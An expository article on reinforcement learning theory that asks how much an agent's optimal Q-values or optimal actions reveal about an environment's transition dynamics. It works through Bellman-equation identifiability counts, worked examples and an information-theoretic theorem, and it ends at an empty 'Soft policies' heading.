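# What optimal behavior reveals about an environment's dynamics

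## Environments, policies and Q-values

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies how an agent can learn to act well by trial and error. The agent may be a program, a robot or a scientist's model of an animal. It observes the state of its environment, acts, and receives a number called the reward. The state then changes, partly because of the agent's action, and the cycle repeats. The agent aims to collect as much reward as it can over time. The environment's dynamics are the rules that govern how its state changes.

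Good behavior depends on an environment's dynamics. Steering that keeps a car on a dry road may put it in the ditch on ice. The reverse inference, from good behavior to the dynamics, is less reliable because two environments that work differently may call for exactly the same actions. How much behavior can reveal about the dynamics is partly a mathematical question, and it bears on an old dispute about whether intelligence requires an internal model of the world. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed that the world is its own best model, so a machine could behave intelligently without an internal description of its surroundings. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) argue the opposite in *General agents contain world models* for agents that can achieve a wide range of goals.

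### Markov decision processes

The usual mathematical description of an environment and a task is a Markov decision process. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, build it from five parts:

- a finite set of n states, such as the possible positions of a vehicle or the possible conditions of a patient;
- a set of m actions, such as directions of travel or choices of medicine;
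- a transition kernel P, where P(s′|s,a) is the probability that the next state is s′ after the agent takes action a in state s;
- a reward function r, where r(s,a) is the reward for taking action a in state s;
- a discount factor γ, at least 0 and less than 1, which makes a reward t steps in the future count for γ^t times its face value.

"Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the current state and action. The discount factor γ keeps the total reward finite and determines how far ahead the agent should plan. With γ = 0.99, rewards matter over roughly 1/(1−γ) = 100 steps.

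"Dynamics" always means the kernel P alone. The reward function defines a task, and one environment can allow many tasks. For example, one robot might fetch mail in a building while another looks for fires there. Richens and colleagues call a Markov decision process without its reward and discount a "controlled Markov process". For each state-action pair, the kernel contains n probabilities that sum to one, so n−1 of them are free. There are nm such pairs, so the kernel has nm(n−1) free parameters.

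A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action in each state, or its probabilities of taking each action. The value of a state under a policy is the expected discounted reward if the agent starts there and follows the policy. At least one deterministic policy attains the highest possible value in every state. V(s) denotes this optimal value, and Q(s,a) denotes the optimal Q-value, which is the expected discounted reward when the agent takes action a in state s and acts optimally from then on. V(s) is therefore the largest Q-value in state s, and any action with that Q-value is optimal. Two actions may tie, so there may be several optimal policies. Watkins and Dayan (1992) point out in *Q-Learning* that the optimal Q-values are still unique.

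### The Bellman equation

To calculate a Q-value, split the future into the next step and everything after it. The next step brings the reward r(s,a). The agent then finds itself in state s′ with probability P(s′|s,a), and the best it can expect from there is V(s′), which arrives one step late and so shrinks by the factor γ. Averaging over the possible next states gives the Bellman optimality equation, after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

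Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′), where V(s′) is the largest Q(s′,b) over all actions b.

Suppose an action brings no immediate reward and leads to a state worth 10 with probability 0.8 and to a state worth 5 with probability 0.2. The expected value of the next state is 9, so with γ = 0.9 the Q-value is 8.1. Some researchers let the reward depend on the next state, s′. The term r(s′) then goes inside the sum over next states, next to γV(s′), so the dynamics affect the immediate reward as well as later ones.

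The equation has exactly one solution, even though Q-values appear on both sides (V is computed from them). The right-hand side can be treated as an update that turns any table of Q-values into a new one. If the entries of two tables differ by at most D, their largest entries in each state also differ by at most D, and averaging over next states cannot increase the difference. The rewards are the same in both and cancel, and multiplying by γ reduces the difference to at most γD. An update that always shrinks differences in this way is called a contraction. Two different tables cannot both solve the equation, because the update would leave both unchanged, and their largest difference D would have to be no larger than γD, which is impossible unless D is zero. A solution always exists because repeated updating converges to it from any starting table. Chen and colleagues show that k rounds of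 updating reduce the largest error to at most γ^k times its initial size, so with γ = 0.9, about 66 rounds reduce it a thousandfold.

Uniqueness also lets us check whether another kernel P′ has the same optimal Q-values as P under the same rewards, without solving the new environment from scratch. We can put the Q-values for P into the Bellman equation with P′ in place of P. If the two sides are equal for every state and action, these Q-values are also optimal for P′, because the equation for P′ has only one solution.

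### Q-learning

Repeated updating of this kind, which specialists call value iteration, works only if one has the kernel. As *Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms* (2026) explains, that rules it out in the typical learning problem, where the transition probabilities are unknown, and Q-learning is the variant that runs on data instead. Christopher Watkins introduced it in 1989. The agent keeps a table with one entry for each state and action. Each time it takes action a in state s, receives a reward r and arrives in state s′, it changes a single entry:

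new Q(s,a) = (1−α) × old Q(s,a) + α × [r + γ × the largest Q(s′,b)].

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the entry moves toward the number in square brackets. That number is the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, with the average over next states replaced by the value for the one next state that occurred. Each sample may differ from the average, but repeated updates average the samples over many visits. In the example above, once the values of the next states are right, the bracket equals 9 on about four visits in five and 4.5 on the rest, and the entry settles at 8.1. The agent never records how often each next state occurred. The entry would also settle at 8.1 if the action always led to a state worth 9.

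Watkins and Dayan proved that the table converges to the optimal Q-values with probability 1. Their theorem requires bounded rewards, a separate table entry for every state and action, and infinitely many trials of every action in every state. The learning rates for each entry must also shrink, slowly enough that they sum to infinity but fast enough that their squares have a finite sum. Agents can thus learn to act optimally without having, in Watkins and Dayan's words, "to build maps of the domains."

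The finished Q-table contains nm numbers, while the kernel has nm(n−1) free parameters. For an environment with 100 states and 4 actions, that is 400 numbers against 39,600. Chen and colleagues define an algorithm as "model-free" if it needs substantially less memory than a full description of the environment. However, in the worst case and ignoring logarithmic factors, plain Q-learning needs about 1/(1−γ) times as much experience as the best methods that estimate the kernel first and then plan with it. Unlike the Q-table, which applies only to the task it was learned for, an estimated kernel can also be reused for new tasks.

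A table of Q-values generally has too few entries to determine an arbitrary transition kernel, but it might be enough if the environment is deterministic. Each state-action pair then leads to a single next state, and one real number might be enough to identify that state from a list.

In Watkins and Dayan's proof, the information about the dynamics is held in an imagined deck of cards, each recording one of the agent's experiences (state, action, next state, reward and learning rate). The deck defines an artificial decision process, which moves by drawing old cards, and the Q-table at any stage of learning is exactly optimal for that process. As the deck grows, the transition probabilities of the artificial process approach the real ones. Ordinary Q-learning uses each card once and discards it. An agent that kept its cards and replayed them endlessly would end up with the optimal actions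 for the sample of transitions it had seen, as it would by planning with an estimated kernel. Watkins and Dayan accordingly describe a continuum between the two approaches. The question here is what an outsider can recover when only the finished table, or only the resulting behavior, remains.

### Identifiability

Statisticians and economists call a quantity identifiable if the data in question fix it uniquely. In *The Identification Zoo*, Lewbel (2018) defines an unknown as identifiable if, given one's assumptions, everything one could know from unlimited data of the available kind determines it. Two candidates for the unknown that would produce the same data are observationally equivalent, and the set of all candidates equivalent to a given one is its equivalence class.

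In a textbook example from economics, Philip Wright noticed in 1915 that an apparent upward-sloping demand curve for pig iron was actually a supply curve, traced out by shifts in demand. Nobody could tell from prices and quantities alone which curve it was, and more years of the same data would not have helped.

Here the unknown is the kernel P, and the data are the agent's Q-values or its actions. If P is not identifiable from these data, no algorithm can recover it with certainty without other data or stronger assumptions. Lewbel stresses that every identification result relies on assumptions. The results here depend heavily on whether the observer knows the rewards, whether any transitions are random, and whether the agent is exactly optimal. Even when the data do not identify P, they can still narrow down the possibilities. In the example with the Q-value of 8.1, someone who knows the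 reward, the discount and the values of all states can deduce that the next state is worth 9 on average, but not which states can come next or with what probabilities.

### Planning, inverse reinforcement learning and the recovery of dynamics

Richens and colleagues group the problem with two better-known ones. All three involve an environment, a goal and a policy, and the task in each is to find a different one of these from the other two.

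| Problem | Starting point | What one seeks |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | dynamics and reward | policy |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | dynamics and policy | reward |
| Recovery of dynamics | policy and reward | dynamics |

In planning, the Bellman equation has one solution. Inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer an agent's reward function from its behavior, can have many. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it is consistent with any behavior. Richens and colleagues note that the reward can be fully determined only from optimal policies in several environments. Similarly, they find that fully determining the dynamics requires optimal policies for several goals. They hope to recover a world model, which they define as an approximation of the transition kernel with a bound on its error.

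The same reversal is possible with values instead of actions. Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026) observe in *Inverting the Bellman Equation* that Q-learning holds P fixed and searches for the Q that satisfies the Bellman equation, but one can also hold Q fixed and search for P.

Both reversals differ from system identification, the engineering discipline of estimating a system's dynamics from records of its states and actions (Zhu, 2026, *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*). Anyone who observes enough transitions can estimate the kernel by counting them, even if the agent is bad at its task. The problem here is to determine how much the agent's competence reveals without those records.

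### The question and three kinds of data

Suppose the observer knows the states, the actions and the discount, but not the true transition kernel P. The dynamics are identifiable if no other kernel P′ would have produced the same data. If the observer knows the reward function, P′ must reproduce the data under that function. If the observer doesn't know it, each P′ can be paired with a different reward function, so the equivalence class of kernels that fit the data is at least as large.

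The answer depends heavily on the kind of data:

- **Q-values for one task.** The observer sees all nm optimal Q-values. The class of rivals is usually infinite once there are more than two states.
- **Optimal actions for one task.** The observer sees only which action is best in each state. The Q-values determine the best actions and also show by how much they are best, so every kernel that matches the Q-values matches the actions too (under the same rewards), and the class is at least as large.
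- **Q-values or optimal actions for many tasks.** The dynamics stay the same while the reward function changes. A rival must now fit the data from every task at once, so each further task can eliminate rivals and never adds any.

Letcher and colleagues illustrate this with a deterministic maze that has a single rewarded goal. The optimal value of a cell is γ^k, where k is the length of the shortest path to the goal. Suppose the left and right doors at a junction lead to different cells, each three steps from the goal. Swapping the doors changes the dynamics at the junction but leaves every Q-value and every optimal action the same. If the goal is then moved closer to one of these cells than to the other, the better door in the original maze is the worse one in the swapped maze.

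## How many environments share the same optimal Q-values in one task

The number depends mainly on what the observer knows about the reward. An observer who knows nothing about it cannot rule out any environment with the right states and actions. Even knowing every reward exactly usually removes only one of the n−1 free parameters of each state-action pair.

### When the reward is unknown

Take any table of numbers Q, with one entry for each state and action, and let V(s) be the largest entry in state s. Then take any transition kernel P and define a reward function by

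r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′).

This is the Bellman equation solved for the reward, so Q satisfies it for P with this reward. The equation has only one solution, so Q must be the table of optimal Q-values for P. The same argument works for any kernel, so every kernel has a reward function that makes Q optimal, and the table doesn't rule out any kernel.

A change in the reward can offset any change in the transition kernel, leaving the optimal Q-values the same. The earlier action with a Q-value of 8.1 brought no reward and led to a state worth either 10 or 5 (with γ = 0.9). If the action always led to the state worth 5, a reward of 3.6 would bring its Q-value back up to 8.1. If it always led to the state worth 10, a penalty of 0.9 would bring it back down. Economists face a similar ambiguity with state-dependent utility, where a choice may reflect either a likely outcome or a highly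 valued one.

The construction is a standard tool, although researchers have mostly used it with the kernel fixed. In *The Policy Cliff*, Xu (2025) changes a Q-table slightly to break a tie between two actions, then uses the formula to find the reward that produces the new table. *IQ-Learn* (2021) uses a "soft" version, which replaces the largest Q-value with a smoothed maximum over actions. The method searches for a Q-function that explains an expert's behavior. It does not need a separate search for a reward, because any Q defines a reward for which it satisfies the soft Bellman equation, as *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) points out. In *From Optimal Actions to World Models*, Batra (2026) uses the special case in which all actions in a state have the same Q-value. In any environment, one can choose the optimal values freely and still find a reward that makes every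 action optimal.

One can compare the sizes of infinite sets of kernels by counting their dimensions, the number of parameters that can vary independently. The set of all kernels has nm(n−1) dimensions. A reward function r(s,a) adds nm more, one for each reward. The Q-table imposes nm equations on the kernel and rewards together, but each equation only fixes one reward once the kernel is given, so the kernel can still vary in all nm(n−1) dimensions.

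Knowing that the environment is deterministic does not help. Each of the nm state-action pairs can lead to any of n states, so there are n^(nm) deterministic kernels, and the formula gives a reward for each.

### When the reward depends only on the current state

Suppose the observer still doesn't know the reward but does know that it has the form r(s), so that all actions in a state bring the same immediate reward. Any difference between the Q-values of two actions, a and b, must then come from where they lead. Subtracting one Bellman equation from the other removes the unknown reward:

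Q(s,a) − Q(s,b) = γ Σ [P(s′|s,a) − P(s′|s,b)] V(s′).

If the two Q-values are 8.1 and 4.5 and γ = 0.9, the expected values of the next state must differ by 3.6/0.9 = 4. They could be 9 and 5 with no reward in the current state, or 8 and 4 with a reward of 0.9.

Comparing one action with each of the others gives m−1 independent equations in each state, or n(m−1) in total. The class of kernels that fit the table therefore has

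nm(n−1) − n(m−1)

dimensions. This count assumes that V is not the same in every state and that at least one kernel with only positive probabilities fits the table. Such a kernel exists if, in each state, the gap between the best and worst Q-values is smaller than γ times the gap between the highest and lowest V. If the gap in some state is larger than that, no kernel fits, because no choice of next states could make one action so much better than another. A reward of the form r(s) can therefore rule out some Q-tables completely, whereas a reward of the form r(s,a) is compatible with any table.

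### When the reward is known

An observer who knows r(s,a) can rearrange the Bellman equation to isolate the unknown kernel:

Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′) = [Q(s,a) − r(s,a)] / γ.

This assumes that γ is above zero; with γ = 0, the Q-values equal the rewards and contain no information about the dynamics. The observer can calculate the right-hand side, which is the expected value of the next state, and any rival kernel must produce the same number. The values V on the left come from the Q-table, so they are the same for all rivals.

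Each state-action pair therefore gives one linear equation in n unknown probabilities. The probabilities must also sum to one, which leaves n−2 of them free. With nm state-action pairs, the class has nm(n−2) dimensions. Letcher and colleagues describe a single task as revealing the average of one known test function over an unknown probability distribution, and many distributions have the same average.

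The count requires that V is not constant and that the equation for each state-action pair has an interior solution, meaning one that gives every next state positive probability. An interior solution exists whenever the required expected value lies strictly between the lowest and highest values of V. The true probabilities need not be interior, since the equation for an action that always leads to the same state can still have an interior solution.

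| What the observer knows about the reward | Equations on the kernel | Dimensions left | 3 states, 2 actions | 100 states, 4 actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing; it may be any r(s,a) | 0 | nm(n−1) | 12 | 39,600 |
| Only that it has the form r(s) | n(m−1) | nm(n−1) − n(m−1) | 9 | 39,300 |
| Every value of r(s,a) | nm | nm(n−2) | 6 | 39,200 |

In the larger environment, knowing both the 400 Q-values and the 400 rewards removes 400 of the 39,600 dimensions, or about 1%. With n states, this share is 1/(n−1), so it falls as n grows.

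The count is the same if the reward depends on the next state, as in Letcher and colleagues' version of the problem. The expected value of r(s′) + γV(s′) must then equal Q(s,a), so r(s′) + γV(s′) replaces V in the conditions above.

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, also count the kernels that remain when the reward is known. They call two models value equivalent if both give the same Bellman updates for a chosen set of policies and value functions. Under a known reward, two kernels share an optimal Q-table exactly when they are value equivalent for the single function V and a set of policies that together take every action in every state. For this case, their general upper bound on the dimension is nm(n−1), the same as for the set of all kernels. The bound is loose because it doesn't use the constraint that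 each state-action pair's probabilities sum to one. Adding this constraint lowers the bound to nm(n−2).

With a known reward, each equation involves the transition probabilities of only one state-action pair. One can therefore change the probabilities for one action in one state without having to adjust any others to preserve the Q-values. Any weighted average of two kernels in the class is also in the class.

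The class also always contains an environment in which every action has at most two possible next states. If an action has three or more, one can shift probability among three of them, keeping the total probability and the expected value fixed, until one of the three probabilities reaches zero. Repeating this leaves at most two possible next states for every action. For example, an environment with 100 states in which any action might lead to any state has the same Q-table and rewards as one in which each action can lead to at most two.

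Knowing the reward approximately constrains the dynamics much less than knowing it exactly. If the observer knows the reward for the action in the earlier example only to within 0.1 of zero, the expected value of the next state could be anywhere from about 8.89 to 9.11. A pair of inequalities replaces the equation, which makes the class of environments smaller but does not reduce its dimension. Small changes in the dynamics also require only small changes in the reward to keep the Q-values the same. If the values of the states range from 0 to 10 and γ = 0.9, moving 1% of an action's probability from some states to others changes the reward needed by at most 0.09.

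### Exceptions to the count

If V is the same in every state, the expected value of the next state doesn't depend on the transition probabilities. The equation therefore rules out no transition probabilities, and all nm(n−1) dimensions remain even when the reward is known. This happens, for example, when the best available reward is the same in every state.

If there are only two states and their values differ, n−2 is zero and a known reward determines the kernel completely. The probability of moving to state 1 is

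P(1|s,a) = (expected value of the next state − V(2)) / (V(1) − V(2)).

If the two states have values of 10 and 5 and the expected value is 9, the probability of reaching the state worth 10 is 4/5 = 0.8, as in the original example. With a third state, the expected value would no longer determine the probabilities. If the third state were worth 9, the action could also lead there every time.

An observer also learns more than usual when the expected value is at either end of the range. If it equals the highest V, the action must lead to a state with that value, because any chance of reaching a lower-valued state would bring the average below the maximum. If only one state has that value, the observer knows the next state for certain. If k states share it, the probabilities can be divided among them in any way, which leaves k−1 dimensions undetermined. The same holds for the lowest V.

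These extreme cases do not arise when V varies and every transition in the true environment has positive probability, because each action then has some chance of reaching both the best and the worst states. The count nm(n−2) is then exact. In many practical environments, however, some transitions are impossible, and the count is only an upper limit (provided V is not constant).

### An example with three states

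A small example shows how different the remaining environments can be. The discount factor γ is 0.9. States 1 and 3 are absorbing, meaning the agent can never leave them. Both actions give a reward of 0 in state 1 and 1 in state 3. State 1 is therefore worth 0, and state 3 is worth 1/(1−0.9) = 10.

In state 2, action b brings no reward and leads to state 1, so Q(2,b) = 0. Action a brings a reward of 0.5 and leads to states 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities t, 1−2t and t, where t can be any number from 0 to 1/2. If action a is the better one, V(2) = Q(2,a) and the Bellman equation is

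V(2) = 0.5 + 0.9 × [t × 0 + (1−2t) × V(2) + t × 10].

Collecting the terms in V(2) gives (0.1 + 1.8t) × V(2) = 0.5 + 9t. The right-hand side is five times the bracket on the left, so V(2) = 5 for every t. Action a is indeed better than action b, whose Q-value is 0. The complete Q-table is therefore the same for every t, and so is the best policy. Both actions have Q-value 0 in state 1 and 10 in state 3, while in state 2 action a has Q-value 5 and action b has 0.

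At t = 0, the agent stays in state 2 forever and collects 0.5 at each step. At t = 1/2, it moves immediately to either permanent ruin or lasting reward, with equal probability. For t between 0 and 1/2, it waits for a while before reaching one of these two outcomes.

The difference appears in the return, which is the total discounted reward. If the agent leaves state 2 after k steps, it has collected 5 × (1 − 0.9^k). It then receives either nothing more or another 10 × 0.9^k, so its return is equally likely to be 5 × 0.9^k below 5 or the same amount above it. The average return is 5 for every t, but the spread depends on t.

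| t | Probabilities of states 1, 2 and 3 after action a | Average steps before leaving state 2 | Q(2,a) | Standard deviation of the return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 1, 0 | never leaves | 5 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.05, 0.9, 0.05 | 10 | 5 | 2.7 |
| 0.25 | 0.25, 0.5, 0.25 | 2 | 5 | 4.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5, 0, 0.5 | 1 | 5 | 4.5 |

The long-run predictions differ even for kernels that are almost the same. At t = 0, the agent never reaches state 1, but for any positive t, however small, it ends up there with probability 1/2.

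The general count allows up to six dimensions for three states and two actions, but if the observer knows the rewards, five of the six state-action pairs fall under the exception for extreme values. For both actions in state 3, the expected value of the next state must be (10−1)/0.9 = 10. Only state 3 has that value, so the observer can infer that it is absorbing. Similarly, both actions in state 1 and action b in state 2 must lead to state 1. For action a in state 2, the expected value of the next state must be (5−0.5)/0.9 = 5, which requires probabilities of t, 1−2t and t for states 1, 2 and 3. The whole class is therefore a line segment, with the safe environment at one end and the gamble at the other.

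The agent is indifferent between the two because its objective counts only expected return. Suppose a new action in state 2 gave a certain return of 4. An agent that maximizes expected return would refuse it for every t. A cautious agent would also refuse it at t = 0, where action a yields 5 for certain, but might accept it at t = 1/2, where action a yields either 0.5 or 9.5. A cautious agent's behavior could therefore help distinguish the environments.

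Kastner, Erdogdu and Farahmand (2023), in *Distributional Model Equivalence for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, study this problem for agents that plan with a learned model. Their example has one state and γ = 1/2. Repeating one action gives a return spread evenly between −2 and 2 in the real environment but exactly 0 in the model. Every policy has a value of 0 in both. An agent that dislikes variance should avoid the action in the real environment, but in the model its choice makes no difference. Kastner and colleagues prove that a model with the right values for every policy is guaranteed to be sufficient for planning only if the agent's objective depends on the expected return alone. The difference in spread comes from random rewards in their example, but from the dynamics in the three-state example.

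### Other policies and discounts

An observer might hope to learn more from the same reward function by looking beyond the optimal policy, or at other discounts.

In the three-state example, optimal Q-values at other discounts don't help determine t, because the value of state 2 is 0.5/(1−γ) for every γ, whatever t is. The Q-values of a policy that always takes action b in state 2 do determine t. Under this policy, state 2 is worth 0, because the agent goes straight to state 1. Taking action a once in state 2 and then following the policy yields 0.5 + 9t.

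Letcher and colleagues show that this doesn't work in general. They construct four-state environments in which the Q-values of all policies at all discounts, for a single reward function, don't determine the kernel. States 2, 3 and 4 are absorbing, and the reward depends on the state the agent enters. One action in state 1 may leave the agent there or take it to any of the other three states, each with the same probability.

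An absorbing state with reward r per step is worth r/(1−γ), whatever the agent does there, so the ratios between the values of the three absorbing states are the same at every discount. The action's transition probabilities affect the Q-values only through the chance of staying in state 1 and the average reward of the absorbing states. If the rewards are 0, 0.5 and 1, moving some probability from the middle state to the other two in equal parts changes neither quantity. Letcher and colleagues prove that, for any choice of rewards, such changes form a family with at least one dimension, and with at least two if the three absorbing states have the same reward. The construction extends to any larger number of states.

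### Mazes and states of equal value

In the three-state example, the candidate kernels differ in how widely they spread the value of the next state around the same average. States with equal values cause a different kind of ambiguity, which remains even if the observer knows that the environment is deterministic.

For a deterministic environment with a known reward r(s,a), the Bellman equation gives the exact value of the next state, [Q(s,a) − r(s,a)]/γ. In *Inferring Transition Dynamics from Value Functions*, Adamczyk (2025) proposes identifying the next state by finding the state with this value. If all states have different values, there is only one match. The method tolerates some error. If the values of any two states differ by more than δ and every Q-value is accurate to within ε, the closest match is correct as long as ε is less than δ/(2/γ + 2). With γ = 0.9, this is about 0.24δ.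 In a small test environment with precisely calculated Q-values, the method predicted the next state correctly for every state and action. If several states have the same value, however, it can only narrow the next state down to that group.

Mazes have many groups of squares with the same optimal value. When the only reward is 1 at the goal, where the episode ends, a square's value γ^k depends only on its distance k from the goal, as in the maze with the two doors. We therefore cannot tell from a move's Q-value which of several squares at the same distance from the goal the move reaches.

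The number of possible environments grows quickly because the options for each move multiply. In an open three-by-three grid with the goal in one corner, the agent has four possible moves in each square, and a move into the outer wall leaves it where it is. One square is at distance 0 (the goal), two are at distance 1, three at distance 2, two at distance 3 and one at distance 4. A move that takes the agent to distance 2 could therefore lead to any of three squares without changing the move's Q-value. Multiplying the options for all 32 moves from the eight squares outside the goal gives about 8.7 billion deterministic environments with the same rewards and Q-table as the real grid.

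In most of these environments, some moves carry the agent across the grid in a single step. Adamczyk suggests narrowing the candidates with assumptions about the environment, for example that the agent can only reach nearby states in one step. If the observer knows that each move leads to a neighboring square or leaves the agent where it is, the number of possible environments falls from 8.7 billion to 16,384. The observer can identify moves into the goal even without this assumption, because the goal is the only square with the highest value.

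Such exact ties are unusual among all possible reward functions. Letcher and colleagues show that for almost every reward function, a single Q-table determines the dynamics of a deterministic environment, but the observer must know that the environment is deterministic. For example, with γ = 0.9, a move that always takes the agent to a square two steps from the goal has the same Q-value as one that takes it to a square one step away with probability 0.474 and three steps away otherwise.

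## What the optimal actions alone reveal in one task

An observer usually sees an agent's actions but not the Q-values behind them. In an environment with 100 states and 4 actions, the observer has a list of 100 choices instead of a table of 400 real numbers.

### Actions without a known reward

If the reward can be any function r(s,a), even the full Q-table cannot rule out any transition kernel, so neither can the optimal actions alone. Two simple kinds of reward show this, and *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) mentions both. The first is a constant reward, which makes every policy optimal in every environment.

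The second reward, unlike a constant one, explains why the agent chose these actions rather than others. It is 1 when the agent takes the action the observer saw it take in that state, and 0 otherwise. Any departure from the observed policy loses reward immediately and gains nothing later, so that policy is the only optimal one, no matter where the actions lead.

If the observer knows that the reward has the form r(s), the second reward is not available, but a constant one still is. The actions therefore rule out kernels only if the observer also assumes that each chosen action is strictly better than the alternatives. Suppose two rooms each have a door marked "hall" and a door marked "garden", and an agent takes the "hall" door in one room and the "garden" door in the other. If every door always led to the place marked on it, the hall would have to be worth both more and less than the garden,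 so the observer can conclude that at least one sign is wrong.

### Inequalities from a known reward

Let π(s) be the action that the agent takes in state s. With a known reward, the policy is optimal exactly when, for every state s and every other action a,

r(s,π(s)) + γ Σ P(s′|s,π(s)) V(s′) ≥ r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′),

where V is the value of each state under the policy. The inequalities mean that the agent could not gain by taking a different action once and then returning to its policy. If no such departure helps, V satisfies the Bellman optimality equation. That equation has only one solution, so no other policy does better either.

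Each action not taken in a state gives one inequality, for a total of n(m−1). If some kernel satisfies them all strictly, the set of kernels that satisfy them still has all nm(n−1) dimensions.

Benac, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Inverse Transition Learning*, use an example with two states, one of which is a goal. If the agent takes action a rather than b in the other state, and both bring the same immediate reward, a must be at least as likely to reach the goal. The choice reveals only this ordering, so the two probabilities could be 0.99 and 0.98, or 0.02 and 0.01. An observer who knew the Q-values could calculate both exactly.

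When the reward has the form r(s), the inequalities only constrain the transition probabilities of the chosen actions relative to those of the other actions. Taken alone, the chosen actions can have any transition probabilities, because the policy is optimal whenever all the other actions lead to the least valuable state. So can the other actions, because the policy is optimal whenever the chosen actions always lead to the state with the highest reward.

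The region can also have an awkward shape, because V itself depends on the kernel. The average of two kernels that share a Q-table under a known reward also has that Q-table, but the same is not true of optimal policies. Imagine two doors, each of which may lead to room X or room Y, and an agent that wants treasure:

| | Left door leads to X | Right door leads to X | X leads to treasure | Y leads to treasure | Better door |
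|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First environment | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.5 | left |
| Second environment | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0 | 1 | left |
| Average of the two | 0.725 | 0.275 | 0.3 | 0.75 | right |

This makes a suitable kernel harder to find than a suitable reward. The survey *Inverse Optimization* (2021) describes the usual inverse problem for Markov decision processes, in which one knows the transition probabilities and looks for the reward. Even when one has only the policy, this search is a linear program, which computers solve efficiently (Ghatrani, 2021, *Percentile and inverse optimization in Markov decision processes*). Ghatrani and Ghate (2023), in *Inverse Markov decision processes with unknown transition probabilities*, look for the transition probabilities instead. A linear program can find a kernel that produces a specified value for every state, but if one specifies only the policy, the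 problem is nonlinear because it multiplies unknown probabilities by unknown values. Ghatrani and Ghate compared three methods for this harder problem on random examples. Sequential linear programming, which solves a series of linear approximations, was the best in both speed and quality.

Benac and colleagues tested how much the inequalities help when data are scarce. They first estimated the kernel by counting transitions recorded from a near-optimal agent. They then changed the estimate as little as they could while making the actions the agent took better than those it did not. In ten random environments with 15 states and 5 actions, planning with the corrected kernel gave a near-optimal action in 76% of states, against 43% with the uncorrected one. But the correction only slightly reduced the kernel's total variation distance from the real dynamics, from 111 to 102. When the researchers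 reversed the ranking of the rewards, the corrected kernel's advantage shrank to 50% against 46%, so much of the gain was specific to the original task.

### The n log m theorem

One can measure the region's size by its share of the volume of all kernels. If the observer starts with a uniform prior over kernels, a policy that leaves half of the volume provides one bit of information, and a policy that leaves a quarter provides two.

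In a task with two states and two actions, the kernel consists of four numbers between 0 and 1, which are the probabilities of moving to state 2 for each action in each state. If the reward is higher in state 2 than in state 1, state 2 is more valuable whatever these numbers are, so the best action in each state is the one more likely to lead there. The optimal policy therefore shows which of the two probabilities is larger in each state. Both orderings are equally likely beforehand in each state, so the policy narrows the possible kernels to a quarter of their original volume, which is two bits of information.

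Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) prove a general version in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*. For any reward r(s) that is not the same in every state, an optimal deterministic policy provides exactly n log₂ m bits about the environment under a uniform prior. The proof shows that the m^n deterministic policies divide the space of kernels into parts of equal volume, one for each policy.

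We can show that the volumes are equal by comparing any two policies. In each state where they choose different actions, we swap the transition probabilities of those two actions. The second policy then moves through the new environment exactly as the first moved through the old one, and it earns the same return because the reward depends only on the state. Every other policy also has a counterpart in the new environment with the same return, so if the first policy was optimal before the swap, the second is optimal after it. The swap only rearranges the entries of the kernel, so it preserves volume, and repeating it restores the original environment. Each policy is therefore optimal in the same volume of environments.

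The parts must also not overlap, which means that ties between policies must be negligible. The difference between two policies' returns is a ratio of polynomials in the transition probabilities, with a denominator that is never zero. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero. One environment in which the two returns differ is enough to show that the function is not zero everywhere. Harwood and colleagues let every action lead to a uniformly random state, except that in one state where the policies disagree, the first policy's action leads straight to the state with the highest reward. The first policy then earns more, so ties have measure zero.

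Knowing the optimal policy therefore leaves 1/m^n of the volume, so it provides log(m^n) = n log m bits of information. Harwood and colleagues prove the same result for agents that maximize average reward over time and, under a mild condition, for agents that maximize total reward over a finite number of steps.

With 10 states and 4 actions, there are about a million policies, so knowing the optimal one provides 20 bits. The kernel has 10 × 4 × 9 = 360 continuous parameters. Those 20 bits narrow the possible kernels to about a millionth of their original volume, the same reduction as shortening every side of a 360-dimensional box by less than 4%. With 100 states and 4 actions, the policy provides 200 bits about 39,600 parameters.

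The swapping argument also implies that all of these bits concern the labels of the actions. Each state has m sets of transition probabilities, one per action, and the policy shows which action has the best set. Under the uniform prior, every assignment of labels to sets is equally likely, so the policy gives no evidence about what the sets contain. For example, seeing the policy does not change the probability that some action in state 1 leads to state 5 more than half of the time. It also does not change the observer's beliefs about the optimal value of each state, because that value does not depend on the labels either.

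### Dependence on the prior and the reward

A policy is a list of n choices among m actions, so no prior can yield more than n log m bits on average. By the theorem, a uniform prior reaches this limit, because all policies are equally likely in advance and the observer cannot predict the choice in one state from the choices in others. Harwood and colleagues show that the average is also exactly n log m bits for any prior density that stays the same when the actions are relabeled separately in each state.

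Most familiar environments lack this symmetry because an action usually has similar effects in different places. For example, suppose a corridor has ten positions and a reward at one end. The observer knows that one button always moves the agent a step left and the other a step right, but not which is which. The agent presses the same button everywhere, so its policy provides one bit of information, compared with ten under the uniform prior.

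Ties can also reduce the figure. Deterministic environments have measure zero under the uniform prior, but an observer may know that the environment is deterministic. In the example with two states and two actions, that leaves 16 possible kernels. For any given state, half of these kernels send both actions to the same next state, and the agent's choice there reveals nothing. If the agent breaks ties at random, its policy provides one bit on average instead of two.

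The proof also requires a reward that depends only on the state. If the reward depends on the action as well, swapping two actions' transition probabilities without swapping their rewards may change which policy is optimal. In the extreme case where the reward is 1 for one particular action in each state and 0 for the others, the optimal policy is the same in every environment, so it provides no information about the dynamics. Harwood and colleagues leave such rewards to future work, along with randomized and near-optimal policies.

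### Soft policies

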